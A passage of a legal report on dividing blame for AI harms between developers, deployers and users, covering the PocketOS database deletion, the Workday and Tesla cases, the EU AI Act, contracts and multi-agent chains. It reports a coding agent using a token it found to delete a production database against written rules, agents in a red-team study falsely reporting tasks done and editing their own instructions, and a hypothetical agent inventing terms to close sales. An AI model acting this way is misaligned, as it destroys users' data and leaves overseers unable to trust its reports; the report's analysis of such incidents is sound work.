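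| | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several only for a majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | $120,000 from the lender and $80,000 from the developer | $200,000 from either | $200,000, all from the lender if the customers choose |
| Lender is bankrupt and pays nothing | $80,000 | $200,000 from the developer | $80,000 |
| Developer is bankrupt and pays nothing | $120,000 | $200,000 from the lender | $200,000 from the lender |

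If both companies can pay, each customer recovers the full $500 under every rule, and the lender ends up paying $120,000 and the developer $80,000. If the lender goes bankrupt, each customer recovers only $200 under several liability. Customers still recover $500 each under joint and several liability, but the developer pays $120,000 more than its share.

Developers will object that this makes them insure their customers' customers. The objection is strong when the developer's share of the fault is tiny. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a company with 1% of the fault can end up paying $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. The objection is weaker when the developer's share is 40%. Somebody has to bear the bankrupt lender's share, and in the lending example the developer was at fault and the borrowers were not. The developer also chose to supply the lender and could have required it to carry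 insurance. But a developer that has to worry about every customer's finances may stop selling to small firms, including careful ones.

The compromise protects the developer in this case, but a few percentage points can greatly change what it owes. If the jury had assigned the developer 51% of the responsibility, it would owe $200,000 instead of $80,000 when the lender could not pay.

### PocketOS: four companies and one deletion

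On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS used the agent through Cursor, a coding tool that was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. In this report's terms, Anthropic was the developer, and Cursor and PocketOS were both deployers.

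PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It looked for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were.

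Railway later recovered all the data, as Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports for the company. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than Crane feared, but the disruption was real, and each of the four companies had contributed something to it:

| Company | Its contribution | In its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model took a destructive step that nobody had asked for, against written rules | It did not decide what the agent could reach |
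| Cursor | Its advertised guardrails against destructive actions did not stop this one | It did not issue the token or design Railway's deletion system |
| Railway | Its programming interface deleted data at once, with no confirmation | The request carried a valid token, and narrower tokens were available |
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere | By Crane's account, nothing warned it what the token could do |

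Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off discussing the model developer's responsibility. He also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer one, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as admitting some culpability.

Railway probably had the easiest precaution to take. It already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but requests from other software took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced the same delay for those requests. Immediate deletion is reasonable for a script that does exactly what an engineer wrote, but less so for an AI agent. Railway knew that agents were using its service, and Crane says it had promoted a tool for connecting them the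 day before the incident.

Cursor's prior knowledge is also a reason to hold it responsible. Crane cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug after an agent kept running commands the user had forbidden. Control is a reason to assign more responsibility to PocketOS, which decided what was in the agent's workspace. Brinsa observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access.

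Separating the attempt from the damage helps divide the blame. Anthropic and Cursor had the most influence over whether an agent would try to delete something without permission. Railway and PocketOS had more influence over whether the attempt would succeed and whether anyone could undo it. Since the failure of one safeguard does not excuse the failure of another, all four companies could reasonably share the blame, and Railway probably has the largest share.

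The agent's "confession" should carry little weight. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what caused the action. Records of the agent's commands and the token's permissions are much better evidence.

### Workday and its customers

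Courts can divide blame between two companies only if the law applies to both. Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which makes software that employers use to screen job applicants, tests whether discrimination law applies to the software maker as well as the employers. Mobley sued Workday in California in 2023 but did not sue the employers that had rejected him. He alleged that Workday's tools had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

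Federal discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and an employer's agents. An agent, in the legal sense, is a person or company that acts for another. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court found in January 2024 that Mobley's complaint alleged too little to treat Workday as an employment agency. That July, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday's software their usual job of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview.

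Before that ruling, Lin gave the parties a hypothetical case, quoted in Workforce Bulletin, in which a vendor knowingly sells employers software that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. If the employers don't know this, they have not discriminated intentionally, and a court cannot add the vendor's knowledge to theirs. The vendor knows, but it isn't the employer, so perhaps nobody would be liable. Treating the vendor as an agent solves this problem because the law then applies to the vendor directly.

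Holding Workday liable would not free the employers, since a company that delegates hiring decisions normally remains responsible for them. It also would not settle how a court should divide a loss between them and Workday. The employer's control over the software would be important. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) notes that some customers could switch the AI features on or off. An employer that let the software reject people and never looked at the results seems more at fault than one that read every application.

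In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, however, that they had applied to different companies, which may have used the software differently. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect applicants against practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects. Maynard Nexsen lists the age claim among those that have survived. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

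### Benavides v. Tesla: one-third to the company

A Florida jury has assigned percentages of responsibility for harm involving an automated system, although it divided them between a company and a user. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

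According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had features to block Autopilot on that kind of road, check by camera that McGee was watching, and brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. After the verdict, DW reports, one of their lawyers said that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere.

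Tesla (2025) answered that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the accident. The Chamber, supporting Tesla, added that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind.

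McGee's admission shows that his inattention was necessary for the crash, but it does not show that a better design would have made no difference. The jury found that both his carelessness and a defect in the car had caused the harm. It gave McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%, and valued the losses at $129 million. Under the Florida Legislature's *Fla. Stat. 768.81*, a defendant in a negligence case owes only its own percentage:

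| | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| What Tesla owes | | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News. His share came to about $86 million, and the plaintiffs lost whatever part of that his settlement did not cover. The Florida statute lets a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to someone who is not a party to the case. A developer could use a rule like this to blame a bankrupt deployer, and the victims would lose compensation for every percentage point of fault it shifted.

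Most of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which several liability does not divide. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) explains that the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them. Tesla argues that Florida law in any case limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes. That would reduce them to about $128 million and Tesla's total to roughly $170 million. Each percentage point of fault would cost Tesla $1.29 million in compensation and, under that cap, could add $3.87 million in punitive damages.

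Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and on July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December, so the percentages could still change or be thrown out.

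The split seems defensible. McGee could have prevented the crash most easily that day, by watching the road, but only Tesla could make Autopilot safer for thousands of inattentive drivers. Unlike Uber, which employed the operator of its test car, Tesla had to answer only for its own carelessness, not the driver's. A business that deploys an AI agent would often have less excuse than McGee, because it has time to test the agent before customers use it.

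### Roles in the EU AI Act and Colorado's rule

The EU's AI Act divides duties instead of losses. It calls the company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name a provider, and the company that uses a system in its work a deployer. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan:

| Provider | Deployer |
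|---|---|
| Manage the system's risks and test it | Use the system as the provider's instructions say |
| Design it so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Make it keep logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Explain its limits in the instructions | Make sure that any data it supplies are suitable |
| Monitor the system after release | Watch for risks, report them and stop using a dangerous system |

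These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

A deployer becomes a provider and takes on the duties in the left-hand column if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially changes such a system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider normally has to cooperate by supplying information and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

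The lender in the example built its agent on another company's model and used the agent under its own name, so under the Act it would be both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The developer would be the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. An agent that only answers questions about loans is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the lender also let it decide who was creditworthy. The lender would then owe the full set of duties.

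Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models. A finding that the model invents terms to close sales seems to belong in that documentation. If the developer left it out, a court dividing the loss would have a good reason to raise the developer's share, though the Act sets no percentages.

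In the United States, Colorado has gone further. Nguyen and colleagues report that its 2026 law on automated decisions requires responsibility to be divided between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule covers claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination law about important decisions that the technology materially influenced. In a case like Mobley's, a court could use it to divide responsibility between the software company and the employer. It would not help customers who lost money through a false promise about a fee, unless the agent had discriminated against them. The term "relative fault" also leaves open whether a court should give more weight to control, knowledge or cost.

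### What contracts change

Developers and deployers often divide responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong. The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims, or a liability cap, which limits what one party can owe the other. Nguyen and colleagues therefore think the split between the two companies is mostly a matter for contract law.

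A liability cap can considerably increase the lender's share of the loss in the lending example. Suppose the contract limits the developer's liability to the lender to one year's fees, or $30,000. The customers collect $200,000 from the lender under joint and several liability. The developer's share of that loss, based on its fault, is $80,000, but the lender can recover only $30,000 from it. The lender therefore pays $170,000, or 85% of the loss, though it was 60% at fault. If the lender had also agreed to indemnify the developer against customers' claims, it could have to pay the full $200,000.

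The customers never signed that contract, so it doesn't normally limit what they can claim from the developer. If the lender is bankrupt, its indemnity is worth little or nothing, and the developer may have to pay the full $200,000. Courts also commonly refuse to enforce clauses that excuse deliberate wrongdoing, and a company cannot transfer its criminal guilt to a supplier.

Private agreements can divide risk sensibly when both sides understand it. Nguyen and colleagues cite Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies like these can negotiate over who will test what and who will pay. But a firm the size of PocketOS usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms, and even a large lender cannot bargain over a flaw that only the developer's testers have seen. If the developer knew about a specific danger and didn't disclose it, a court should be slow to treat the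 contract as a fair division of that risk.

### Chains of agents from several suppliers

Companies that sign a contract have at least chosen each other. In newer systems, a coordinating agent splits a request into smaller tasks and passes them to specialized agents that other companies may have built. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, points out that perhaps no human chose the combination of agents that did the work. A deployer may not know which agents acted for it.

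Suppose the lender's agent becomes such a coordinator. A borrower asks about the fee, and the coordinator passes the question to a second company's research agent, which consults a third company's database of loan terms. The database contains an old entry listing the fee as refundable within 14 days. The research agent shortens this to "refundable", and the coordinator repeats it to the borrower. Each of the three steps was necessary for the false promise, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and none of the suppliers has seen the whole exchange.

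Existing rules are a poor fit for harm involving AI agents from several companies. Srinivasan notes that product liability's doctrine for component suppliers assumes a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Vicarious liability requires someone who authorized the work. Courts can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed, and these systems usually don't record what one agent passed to another. California's AB 316 prevents companies from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it doesn't settle which company should pay.

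Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the company that built each agent. She also wants a standard way to identify agents. One of her suggestions for dividing the loss is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give the developer a reason to work only with reliable suppliers and keep good records. But it could be unfair if the deployer had chosen the suppliers, so the presumption should probably fall on whichever company decided which agents the coordinator could call.

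An experiment with AI agents suggests that courts would need to treat the records with care. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make agents misbehave on isolated machines, where the agents had email, chat and control over their own files. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the machine's state showed that it had not, so a log made of agents' own reports could mislead a court. The agents could also edit the files containing their operating instructions. An instruction that led to harm might have come from the model's developer, the person who set up the agent, another agent or the agent itself, and a court would need a history of those files to tell which.

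Joint and several liability would spare victims some of this work, because they could sue a single company. They would still have to prove that it had done something wrong, and they would often need records held by the companies to do so.
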